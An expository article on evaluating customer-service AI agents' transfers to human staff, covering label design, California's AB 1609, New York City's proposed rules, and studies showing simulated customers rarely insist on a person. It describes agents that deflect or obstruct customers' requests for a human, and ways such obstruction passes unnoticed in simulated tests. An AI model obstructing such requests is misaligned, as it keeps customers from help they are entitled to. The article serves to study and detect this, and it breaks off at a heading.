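Suppose a test has 200 cases and the policy requires a transfer in 40 of them. Of the other 160, a weaker agent can solve 100 and a stronger one 150. Suppose also that each agent transfers exactly the customers it can't help. Precision, the share of an agent's transfers that were due, then depends heavily on how the cases are labeled.

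| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers the policy requires | 40 | 40 |
| Transfers for lack of ability | 60 | 10 |
| Precision with one label for all agents | 40% | 80% |
| Precision with labels adjusted to each agent | 100% | 100% |

Using the same labels for both agents penalises the weaker one for transferring cases it was right to recognise it couldn't resolve, but adjusting the labels to each agent's ability hides the fact that it resolves fewer cases. A company choosing between the two models needs the shared labels, because it will pay for the 50 extra transfers. Adjusted labels are what a developer needs to test whether an agent recognises its own limits.

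To adjust the labels, evaluators have to measure the agent's ability before the scored runs. They can remove the transfer tool, run the agent several times on each solvable case, and record how often it succeeds without breaking the policy. A transfer is due if that rate falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. They then freeze the label. A few runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, so it makes sense to pool similar cases. If an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 runs, for example, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Removing the tool may also change the agent's behaviour, for instance by leading it to make a forbidden payment when it would otherwise have transferred the customer.

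### A window for the transfer

If a label allowed only one correct turn for the transfer, agents would fail for harmless differences in style. For example, one agent might explain the refund limit before transferring the customer, while another might transfer her first and let staff explain. Both would pass if the label allowed a window of several turns.

In the run below, a turn is one message from the customer and everything the agent does before her next one.

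| Turn | What happens | A transfer in this turn is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reports the cracked machine and asks for $640 back. The agent asks for her email address. | Early |
| 2 | She gives it. The agent finds an account and asks for her postcode. | Early |
| 3 | She asks why it needs the postcode, and the agent explains. | Early |
| 4 | She gives the postcode. The agent confirms her identity and sees the price. | On time |
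| 5–6 | The agent explains the limit and notes the damage. | On time |
| 7–11 | The agent asks for photographs and offers store credit. | Late |
| 12 | She is still waiting for a decision. | Late |

A transfer in turn 1 would be too early, even though she turns out to need a person, because the agent has only her word for the price. If the order shows $460, the agent can pay the refund itself. Staff would also have to check her identity themselves. Transferring too early in a case that needs staff is a smaller fault than transferring unnecessarily, so evaluators should record the two separately.

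In general, if the evidence becomes available in turn *o* and the label allows *w* further turns, a transfer in turn *t* is on time when

*o* ≤ *t* ≤ *o* + *w*.

Here *o* is 4 and *w* is 2, so a transfer in turn 12 is six turns late. The window should open at the turn when the agent could first have looked at the order, so that turn is *o*. If the window opened when the agent actually looked, an agent could put off looking until turn 10 and still be on time in turn 12. An agent can also delay *o* by asking for irrelevant details before the email address, so the label should include a final limit, such as turn 8, that applies whatever happens before it.

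Each ground for a transfer has its own window. If the same customer asks for a person in turn 2 and the shop promises one to anybody who asks, the window for her request opens in turn 2. A transfer in turn 5 is on time for the refund but late for her request. Recording a separate result for each ground preserves both facts.

Nobody has established that two extra turns is the right number. The Taobao experiment supports early transfers but doesn't show how early they should be. Evaluators can at least score the same transcripts with *w* set to 1, 2 and 3, and check whether the ranking of the agents changes.

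### California's 15 minutes

California's Assembly Bill 1609 will give many customers in the state a legal basis for asking to speak to a person. The governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the final text. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

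The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and customers whose account address is in California. During at least its regular business hours, such a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human on every platform where it provides customer service. Commonly understood commands, menu choices and spoken requests all qualify. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

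- connect her to a person within 15 minutes of the request, or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with her.

After the customer is connected, the business must also try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

The law's exceptions matter to anyone writing labels. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law doesn't cover services with a free option and a paid upgrade, channels reserved for other businesses, consumer reporting agencies, or hospitals' communications about health care, including billing. It also exempts telecom and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. A business without telephone service on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add it if customers can reach a person promptly some other way. Emergencies and unforeseen circumstances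 beyond the business's control excuse a failure to comply.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the good faith requirement by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance. One missed transfer in a test therefore does not prove a violation, and a company may well want a stricter label than the law requires.

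Because the law allows either response, a label should accept a booked call as well as a transfer, provided the agent gives a time for the call and doesn't just say "A colleague will be in touch". The 15 minutes also include any wait for a free member of staff, which most simulations can't measure because they have no queue. A test can check that the agent starts the transfer or books the call within a turn or so of the request, but measuring how long real customers wait requires live records.

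### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules that are broader in some respects than California's law. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that they cover older phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and may apply to businesses outside the city that deal with its residents. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* notes that the city's announcement gives no minimum business size, so the rules could apply to small shops that California's law does not cover.

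Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) lists three practices that the city would treat as deceptive and unconscionable. The first is hiding from customers that they are dealing with an automated system. The second is advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their questions, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. The third is failing to offer a single-step way to reach a person or, if nobody is available, instructions for getting human help later. National Law Review adds that these instructions would also be enough when the queue is unreasonably long.

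A single step could be a button, a menu option or a voice command. Infobae reports that the customer would not have to justify her request or go through more automated stages. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, adds that the step must put her in line for a human and give an estimated wait. The alternatives include a phone number, an email address, the hours when staff are available, and a callback with a stated timeframe. Brinsa describes a public comment from a pharmacy customer who would have been content with a voicemail inbox.

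A business that offers neither the single step nor an alternative would be presumed to have broken the rules unless it could show otherwise. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation within two years of an earlier penalty. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rules would not cover airlines and national banks because they fall under federal jurisdiction, but National Law Review treats the position of banks as unsettled. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the chatbot rules as proposed on 26 November, so any label based on them is provisional.

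The single-step requirement could reverse part of the label for the espresso machine case. Asking for an email address and a postcode is sensible when the refund limit is the only reason to transfer. But if the customer has asked for a person, those questions could count as extra automated steps before she reaches the queue, in which case a transfer in turn 1 would be on time.

### The case for one attempt first

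Many companies would rather have the agent try once to help before it transfers a customer who asks for a person. She may have asked out of habit or because an older chatbot failed to help her, and her problem may take seconds to fix. CCMA's *Designing Handoffs* (2026), a guide from a British contact-centre association, says customers are increasingly willing to start with self-service if it works.

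Whether an attempt saves her time depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the wait for a person is *W* minutes, an attempt takes *a* minutes, and it succeeds with probability *q*. Going straight to the queue takes *W* minutes. Trying first takes *a* + (1 − *q*)*W* minutes on average, so it saves time when *q* is greater than *a*/*W*.

According to older figures from the consultancy Gartner, which the city cited and Under30CEO repeats, chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. If the queue for a person is ten minutes and the chatbot's attempt takes one, letting it try first would cut the average wait to 5.2 minutes for returns, but only to 9.3 for billing disputes. If the attempt took three minutes, customers with billing disputes would wait 11.3 minutes on average, longer than if they had gone straight to the queue. Today's agents may do better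 than this, but customers who have asked for a person may be less willing to cooperate, or have harder problems, than chatbot users in general.

An agent can avoid the trade-off by putting the customer in the queue immediately and offering to help while she waits. She can leave the queue if the attempt works, and a failed attempt doesn't lengthen her wait. The calculation above supports trying to help first only when the company can't do both at once.

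Most customers seem to prefer a person if the wait is short. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, would wait more than five minutes.

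CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, also told legislators that the April version of the bill would raise costs and affect the quality of service. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation called the five-minute limit in a still earlier version too rigid. The final law allows 15 minutes or an appointment, which answers part of that complaint. According to National Law Review, the law professor Adam Levitin raises a different concern about New York's proposal, that a human who must follow a script or lacks the authority to fix the problem may be no more useful than the chatbot. In the espresso machine case, a transfer to someone who also can't approve $640 wouldn't solve the customer's problem.

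The strongest reason to limit attempts is that an agent allowed one attempt can easily make three by treating each new question as part of the first. A label that permits an attempt should therefore limit it to one reply and require a transfer if the customer repeats her request or the reply doesn't solve the problem.

California's AB 578 lets food delivery platforms try automation first when a customer complains, but Restaurant Dive reports that they must let the customer reach a person promptly if automation can't address the issue. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *automation refunds and rights to a human*. A shop could adopt the same rule as its own policy.

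### One request under four rules

The next table shows how four rules would apply to the $60 refund, which the agent can issue on its own. We assume that each law covers both the customer and the shop, that the shop closes at night, and that New York adopts its proposal unchanged.

| What the customer does | Transfer only if outside the agent's scope (τ-bench) | Human if automation fails | California from 2027 | New York proposal |
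|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for a person | Not due | Not due if the refund goes through | Not due | Not due |
| Asks at noon, with staff free | Not due | Due if the agent fails to help | Due, or a booked call | Due in a single step |
| Asks at noon, with a very long queue | Not due | Due if the agent fails to help | A booked call is enough | Instructions for reaching a person are enough |
| Asks at 3 a.m. | Not due | Due if the agent fails to help, though nobody may be there | Not due under this law | Instructions for reaching a person are enough |

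California's law doesn't forbid the agent to keep helping after the noon request, so the agent may still make its one attempt as long as the connection or appointment comes in time. Under New York's proposal, making her sit through that attempt before she joins the queue would probably break the single-step requirement. If the refund were $640, the shop's own limit would make a transfer due in every row and column, whether or not she asked.

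Test writers can produce most of these cases from one script by changing the customer's address, the time of day and the length of the queue. When a customer asks for a person in her first message, however, the agent doesn't yet know where she lives, and asking would delay the transfer. A shop with customers in several states may find it simplest to entitle everyone to a person on request, which also gives evaluators a single rule for labeling.

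## Why simulated customers can hide obstruction

Evaluators can label a transfer as due as soon as the customer asks for a person, but this affects the results only if some test customers ask. Simulated customers may rarely ask, and may drop the request when the agent deflects it. An agent that keeps real customers from reaching staff could therefore pass the test with almost no obstruction recorded.

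### How the request disappears

Suppose a shop promises to transfer any customer who asks for a human. A customer wants $60 back for a cracked espresso machine, and because an older chatbot once wasted her afternoon, she opens by asking to speak to someone. The agent replies that it can help her and asks for her email address. She asks again, more sharply, and the agent asks for her order number. A real customer might ask a third time, call the shop or close the chat.

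If a simulated customer's hidden instructions don't mention asking for a human agent, she has little reason to ask for one. If she asks anyway and the agent offers to help her itself instead, the quickest way to reach her goal is to give it her email address. The agent issues the refund, and she thanks it and ends the conversation. The run passes the state check because the final database is correct.

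With the $640 machine, the agent may keep asking for photographs until the simulated customer accepts that nothing more can be done and ends the conversation. The run passes again, because this is a no-change task.

Test writers also have a reason to keep unscripted requests out. Yao and colleagues wrote each τ-bench instruction so that the policy allowed only one outcome. They ran a draft with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation, and reworded the instruction until they were certain it was unambiguous. If a customer demanded a person in some runs and not in others, the outcome could vary, because some agents would transfer her before finishing the refund. Removing this variation makes sense when testing refunds, but a test of obstruction needs customers who sometimes make unscripted demands for a person.

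τ-bench itself has no need for customers who insist, because its policies don't promise a human on request. The trouble starts when a company that does promise a human borrows the same kind of simulated customer.

### Sixty obstructions or three

A hypothetical agent obstructs 60% of clear requests for a person. Evaluators run 500 conversations with it, read every transcript and catch every obstruction. The number of obstructions they find still depends on how many customers ask for a person, assuming each asks at most once.

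| Customers who ask | Requests | Expected obstructions | 95% interval for the obstruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 5% | 25 | 15 | 39% to 79% |
| 1% | 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |

The last column shows the true obstruction rates compatible with the result. With 100 requests, the evaluators can be fairly sure that the agent obstructs about half of all requests or more. Three obstructions in five requests could come from an agent that obstructs one request in six or one that obstructs nearly all of them. Zero obstructions in five requests would also be weak evidence that the agent rarely obstructs, because the interval would extend up to 52%.

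A smaller test may contain no requests for a human. If each customer asks for one with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* customers asks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 0.37. The chance that the evaluators see no obstruction is higher, at 0.55, because the agent handles some requests properly.

The rate at which customers ask for a human also affects which agent scores higher. Suppose every obstructed conversation counts as a failure. The agent loses 12 percentage points if 20% of customers ask, but only 0.6 points if 1% do. Now suppose the agent obstructs because it persists in general, and that this persistence gains it 3 points elsewhere in the test by helping it finish difficult repairs. With simulated customers who ask 1% of the time, it would score 2.4 points higher than an otherwise identical agent that transfers on request. With real customers who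 ask 20% of the time, it would score 9 points lower. A developer who chose the version with the higher simulated score would therefore keep the one that does worse with real customers. The two agents would tie at a request rate of 5%.

Running more conversations is a wasteful way to get more requests for a human. If 1% of simulated customers ask for one, evaluators need about 10,000 conversations to get 100 requests. Barres and colleagues reported a cost of about 14.5 cents per conversation with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, so 10,000 would cost about $1,450. If the instructions told every customer to ask, 100 conversations would be enough, at a cost of about $15.

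### People and simulators on the same tasks

The 1% and 20% are invented, but there is evidence that simulated customers are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States. They played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The study then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

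An index from 0 to 100 combines the results by averaging six scores. Four cover how the customer communicates, shares information, handles uncertainty, and reacts to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of human participants compared with one another scored 92.7.

For each behaviour, the score depends on how often the simulator shows it (*M*) and how often people do (*H*):

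100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, with phrases such as "on second thought", while people did so in 8.4%. The score for that behaviour is 100 × 2 × 8.4 / (19.1 + 8.4), or about 61. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

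In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human participant bluntly rejected it and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking number and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. A customer this accommodating would probably also accept the agent's offer of more help after asking for a human.

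Zhou and colleagues found that simulators generally used less accusatory language than people and changed approach more often. However, they counted these behaviours by matching words and phrases across all messages, without checking which ones followed an agent's mistake. The simulators also varied widely. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 on reaction to errors, close to the 93.5 for people, while Qwen3-235B scored 56.3, despite having the highest score for communication style among the simulators in the main table.

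The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing customers than with people. This may be partly because simulated customers tend to volunteer names, order numbers and dates that real customers give only when asked. Volunteering these details could also reduce requests for a person, since customers have less reason to ask for someone else when their problem is being solved. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or act as users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to realism.

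Telling the simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but didn't use more emotional language. Its score for reaction to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tried only one such prompt, so a better one might work.

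The participants in the human baseline may themselves have been more patient than real customers. They were paid to play a part and had no real suitcase or refund to lose. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants hadn't played the customer well enough, and one criterion was whether they had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. A participant who demanded a human agent and then gave up might have failed that check, even though real customers do the same.

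Asking the simulated customer to rate the conversation afterwards is also unlikely to expose obstruction. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than theirs on a five-point scale. The participants also considered 33% of the conversations that passed τ-bench to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, although some of these may have been correct refusals.

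### Customers who walk away

A person with a real stake can decide the conversation isn't worth continuing. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied this using 2,790 real conversations between an LLM sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service for parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Chen took each conversation at up to three points, after roughly 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's messages. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying:

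| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Resisting | 0 |
| Exploring | 1 |
| Engaging | 2 |
| Considering | 3 |
| Deciding | 4 |

Both messages followed the same history, so the difference between them shows how the simulator departs from the real customer at that point. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 stages closer to a purchase than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 stages closer for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the sampled real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that showed the customer considering a purchase was 21.9% for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones. When a real customer put the agent off and went silent, the simulated one tended to ask about the price.

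The gap between buyers and non-buyers was modest (0.38 standard deviations), but it persisted when Chen used a simulator or a classifier from another model family. Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. This cut the average error to a fifth of its earlier size but barely changed the gap, which was still 0.34 standard deviations. The simulator had become less interested in general, including when it played customers who went on to buy.

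In customer service, the equivalent failure would be a simulated customer who stays cheerful while the agent deflects three requests to speak to a person. Real customers might insist or leave, and evaluators would have to look for both. But declining to buy something is different from demanding a person, because someone with a broken espresso machine has a reason to stay that someone tired of a sales pitch does not. Chen's test also covered only single messages from one service, not whole simulated conversations. It supports the view that simulators underplay reluctance, but it doesn't show how often simulated customers would ask for staff.

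### Simulators that argue more than people

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most of the simulators tested argue more than people do, which suggests that simulated customers are not simply too docile. Huang used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a claim the user had made. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real and simulated message disputed the reply or insisted on the user's position.

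| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more often than real users, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges, compared with 21.4% for the real users in the same conversations. This is evidence against the claim that all simulators are submissive.

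But Luna and real users pushed back in different situations. Real users were 12.3 percentage points more likely to push back when the assistant disagreed with them. Luna pushed back equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed, and its rate depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant challenged the user, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% if it judged the position incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. In 20 conversations where the assistant endorsed a false claim the user had made, Luna corrected the claim in 10, and no real user did.

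A simulator that acts like a fact-checker might accept the reply "I can sort that out for you here" because nothing in it is clearly false, while a real customer might object simply because she isn't getting what she asked for. This is a guess, since WildChat users were not trying to reach staff and Huang therefore didn't test this situation.

The result also depends on the simulator. A second GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement much as people do, although they argued more overall. The measurement is also uncertain. When Huang had two other models judge pushback, one found a difference for Luna in the same direction and the other found almost none. An evaluator would need to test the simulator they use, because one that argues often may not insist on a human.

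### Low error rates and high realism ratings

Some evidence also supports using simulated customers. Yao and colleagues read the 40 failed conversations in a sample of 115 retail runs. They traced four, or 3.5% of all runs, to a mistake or ambiguity in the customer's instructions, and the rest to the agent. They also think customers who make mistakes or don't know the policy are realistic, and that agents should be able to cope with them.

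Barres and colleagues examined the simulated customer more directly. Two people reviewed each conversation and marked any message in which the customer broke the instructions, misused a tool or said something unnatural or inconsistent. They called an error critical if it stopped the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
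| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. Critical errors occurred in six retail conversations and three telecom conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in total errors is clearer.

These checks measure whether the simulated customer follows her script, but a customer who follows it perfectly can still hide obstruction. If her instructions don't mention asking for a human, she makes no error by never asking for one. Reviewers might even count an unscripted demand for a human as an error. Their examples of critical errors include a customer who expresses a wish that contradicts her assigned goal, which could describe someone who gives up on the refund and insists on speaking to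 staff. Lowering the error rate could therefore hide more obstruction.

Realism ratings address the question more directly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to companies on X. Its simulated customer has a full account of what went wrong, reveals it gradually depending on how the agent responds, and can accept a solution or leave. People with at least two years' experience in service jobs rated 200 of the conversations, and the average realism score was 4.12 out of 5. When they rated whether the conversation ended believably, 94.8% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

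These customers walked out of about 1% of restaurant conversations when the agent was GPT-5, and 48% of retail ones when it was GPT-4o mini. So a test can be designed to let simulated customers run out of patience and leave. Evaluators should still check who leaves and why, as Chen's result suggests, because there permission to lose interest changed the wrong customers.

One of the benchmark's 184 complaint categories, "Live Support Access Failures", is among the ten on which agents performed worst. However, Ng and colleagues scored how fairly the agent treated the customer and what remedy it offered, not whether it transferred her, so the low score doesn't measure obstruction.

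The choice of simulator mattered here too. With GPT-5 as the customer, Qwen3-32B scored 3.09 out of 5 for complaint handling, GPT-4o scored 2.91 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.73. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer, Gemini scored 3.23, GPT-4o 2.98 and Qwen 2.78, reversing the order. A developer choosing among these three would have picked a different agent depending on the simulator. Two other agents scored higher than all three with both simulators.

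### Why plausible transcripts are not enough

Raters usually judge one conversation at a time. A simulated customer who never asks for a person is believable, because many real customers never ask. But if one real customer in five does ask, the probability of 200 conversations without a request is 0.8^200, which is practically zero. Every transcript in such a set could still get full marks for realism, because the fault appears only when someone counts the requests across the whole set.

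Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of simulator quality detect faults of this kind in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started with simulated users that worked with agents to build things such as web apps and games, then deliberately degraded these users in ten ways, including by telling them to approve broken or incomplete work. A good measure should give the degraded versions lower scores.

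Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were higher for the simulated users who approved broken work than for the normal ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed new measures that together detected all ten faults, including this one. But when only 10% to 50% of the simulated users in a group had this fault, their measures of group behaviour identified the affected groups no better than chance. Approving a broken app differs from accepting a deflected request, but in both cases the user settles for less than she asked for and can still look natural.

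### Counting the requests

Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted accusations and changes of approach, Chen measured resistance to buying, and Huang measured disagreement. None of them counted how often a customer asked for a human, so the claim that simulated customers hide obstruction is an inference from related behaviour. The inference is reasonable, given the evidence that simulated customers make tasks easier and underplay reluctance, but these studies give no way to calculate how many obstructions a particular test has missed.

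Surveys of customer preferences don't provide the missing rate either. One survey cited during California's debate over its chatbot law found that most consumers preferred a short wait for a person. But it came from a company, and companies that sell or run customer service may have an interest in the answers. Even an impartial survey would only show what people say they prefer, and many who prefer a person will still accept a quick refund from a chatbot.

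Evaluators should count the requests for a human in their own test and report the number next to any obstruction rate. "No obstruction in 500 conversations" could mean no obstruction in 100 requests, or that nobody asked. Evaluators should also record how many times each customer asked. Suppose an agent always deflects the first two requests and transfers on the third. If 80% of customers ask again after each deflection, 64% of those who ask for a human will reach one. If only 30% ask again, 9% will. The agent behaves identically in both cases, but most of the first group get a late transfer and most of the second get none. If the agent can solve the second group's problems, the state check may pass nearly all of those conversations.

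A test can include simulated customers who resist or refuse to cooperate, but even if they ask for a person as often as real customers do, the measured obstruction rate can be wrong if they ask in different conversations. Suppose the agent fails to solve the problem in 100 of 500 conversations. Real customers make 100 requests for a person, 80 in the failed conversations and 20 in the rest. The agent obstructs 70% of requests after a failure and 20% of the others, so it obstructs 56 + 4 = 60 requests. If simulated customers make 100 requests spread evenly across all conversations, only 20 come from failed conversations and 80 from the rest. The same agent then obstructs 14 + 16 = 30 requests, and its measured obstruction rate falls from 60% to 30%.

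## Building test customers who ask for a human

To test whether an agent obstructs requests for a human, evaluators need simulated customers who ask at known points and a known number of times. Ordinary simulated customers are probably too cooperative to do this unprompted, so evaluators have to write the requests into the test. In the examples below, the shop promises a human to anyone who asks, the agent's policy includes that promise, and staff are available.

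### Four things to vary

A test set for obstruction varies four things separately:

- whether a transfer is due on other grounds
- whether the customer asks for a person
- how many times she asks if the agent deflects her
- whether she then gives up and leaves

The price of the espresso machine determines whether the agent can give the refund itself. It can refund $60, but $640 needs staff. The evaluators write seven customers for each price, which makes 14 versions of the scenario. One of the seven never asks for a person. The other six ask up to one, two or three times, with two customers for each limit. After reaching the limit, one leaves the chat and the other drops the request and answers the agent's questions.

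The $60 versions matter most for measuring obstruction because the customer's request is the only reason to transfer her. In the $640 versions, an agent that ignores her request may still transfer her once it sees the price, which makes it look more responsive than it is. The customer who asks once and then cooperates is also worth including, because an ordinary state check would pass an agent that deflected her request and paid the refund.

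Suppose the evaluators write 20 scenarios like this one. Four runs of each asking version give 960 conversations, and 24 runs of each version without a request give another 960. At the cost per conversation that Barres and colleagues reported, all 1,920 would cost about $280. The six asking customers behave alike until the agent answers their first request, so all 960 of their conversations can be used to measure that answer. This works only if the simulator doesn't have the later instructions from the start, because a simulated customer with instructions to walk out later may sound angrier from the beginning. A program can give the simulator each instruction only when it is needed.

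### Matched pairs

An agent that transfers 90% of the customers who ask for a person may be honouring their requests, or it may transfer 90% of everybody. Matched pairs can distinguish the two. Both customers in a pair have the same name, order, complaint and tone, but one adds "I'd like to speak to a person, please." The other adds a sentence of similar length that requests nothing in particular, such as "I'd like to get this sorted out today, please." The effect of the request is

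transfer rate with the request − transfer rate without it.

If an agent transfers 90% of the $60 customers who ask for a human and 5% of those who don't, the effect of asking is 85 percentage points. If the rates are 90% and 88%, the effect is 2 points, and the request barely changes what the agent does. Each test customer needs several runs.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used the same logic to test measures of simulator quality. They paired each normal conversation with an altered one that had the same opening message, starting files and agent but differed in one part of the simulator's set-up. They calculated the average difference in score and the share of pairs in which the normal conversation scored higher, counting ties as half. A similar share would suit the $640 pairs. Both customers should reach staff, so evaluators can count how often the one who asks for a human reaches them first.

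If the customer asks for a human later in the conversation, chance differences in the earlier turns can make it harder to isolate the effect of the request. To avoid this, evaluators can save the conversation and the database just before the request, then continue from two copies, adding the request to only one.

The same customers can also test whether an agent follows its policy. *XYEval* (2026) gives an example from the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the policy doesn't promise a human on request. A customer demands compensation for flights that have already landed, then insists on a supervisor. The agent transfers the customer, which *XYEval* classifies as unhelpfully giving in to pressure. If the policy promised a human to anyone who asked, the transfer would be correct. Running identical customers with and without that promise in the policy shows whether the agent follows the policy or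 transfers anyone who insists.

### What a frustrated customer tests

Telling the simulator that the customer is frustrated is simpler, but it doesn't control whether she asks for a person, and it also changes her tone.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated difficult customers in a more controlled way in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. Their simulated customers could ask for services the agent doesn't offer, drift off topic, lose patience, or send very short or unfinished messages. The researchers tested five agent models on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 tasks based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about train, restaurant and other bookings. Each model attempted each task four times.

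To simulate an impatient customer, for example, one language-model call checks whether the agent has said it can't do what she wants. Another tracks which details she has provided, so the program can tell when she has given them all and is still waiting. Either event can trigger an outburst, and the probability rises each time one occurs. The program chooses at random between an insult, a threat and a demand to hurry up, and another call writes the message. After her first outburst, the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

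The table shows the share of τ-bench tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Off topic | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235b | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30b | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
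| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Customers who went off topic lowered every agent's score the most. Impatience barely affected GPT-4.1-mini's score, although the share of its messages containing an apology rose from 2% to 12%. These are older models, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

Shim and colleagues also built a prompt-only simulator, whose instructions described the difficult behaviours but which had none of the extra checks. They compared the two simulators using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and customers who combined two behaviours. On MultiWOZ, the prompt-only customers reduced the agent's success rate from 93.5% to an average of 88.3% over six combinations, while the full simulator's customers reduced it from 92.7% to 80.9%. The prompt-only customers were slightly harder for the agent in only one combination, off-topic talk with requests for unavailable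 services. Customers in both simulators usually gave the agent all the information it needed, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. Human annotators found the full simulator's difficult behaviour more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

The study supports moving decisions out of the prompt and into a program, but its main results don't measure transfers, because the researchers removed the transfer tool after agents used it too freely in an earlier trial. That trial ran 60 τ-bench tasks four times each, giving 240 conversations per set. The table shows the share of conversations in each set that led to a transfer.

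| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.1% | 24.2% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7% | 16.3% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 | 11.3% | 32.5% | 31.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini transferred impatient customers about five times as often as cooperative ones. Insults, threats and demands to hurry are not requests for a person, although the simulator may sometimes have added such a request. An agent that responds mainly to anger could do well in a test where every customer who asks for a person is furious, then deflect polite customers who ask for one in live service. To separate the effect of tone from that of the request, evaluators need both calm and angry pairs of test customers, with one customer in each pair asking for a person and the other not.

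### A ladder of requests

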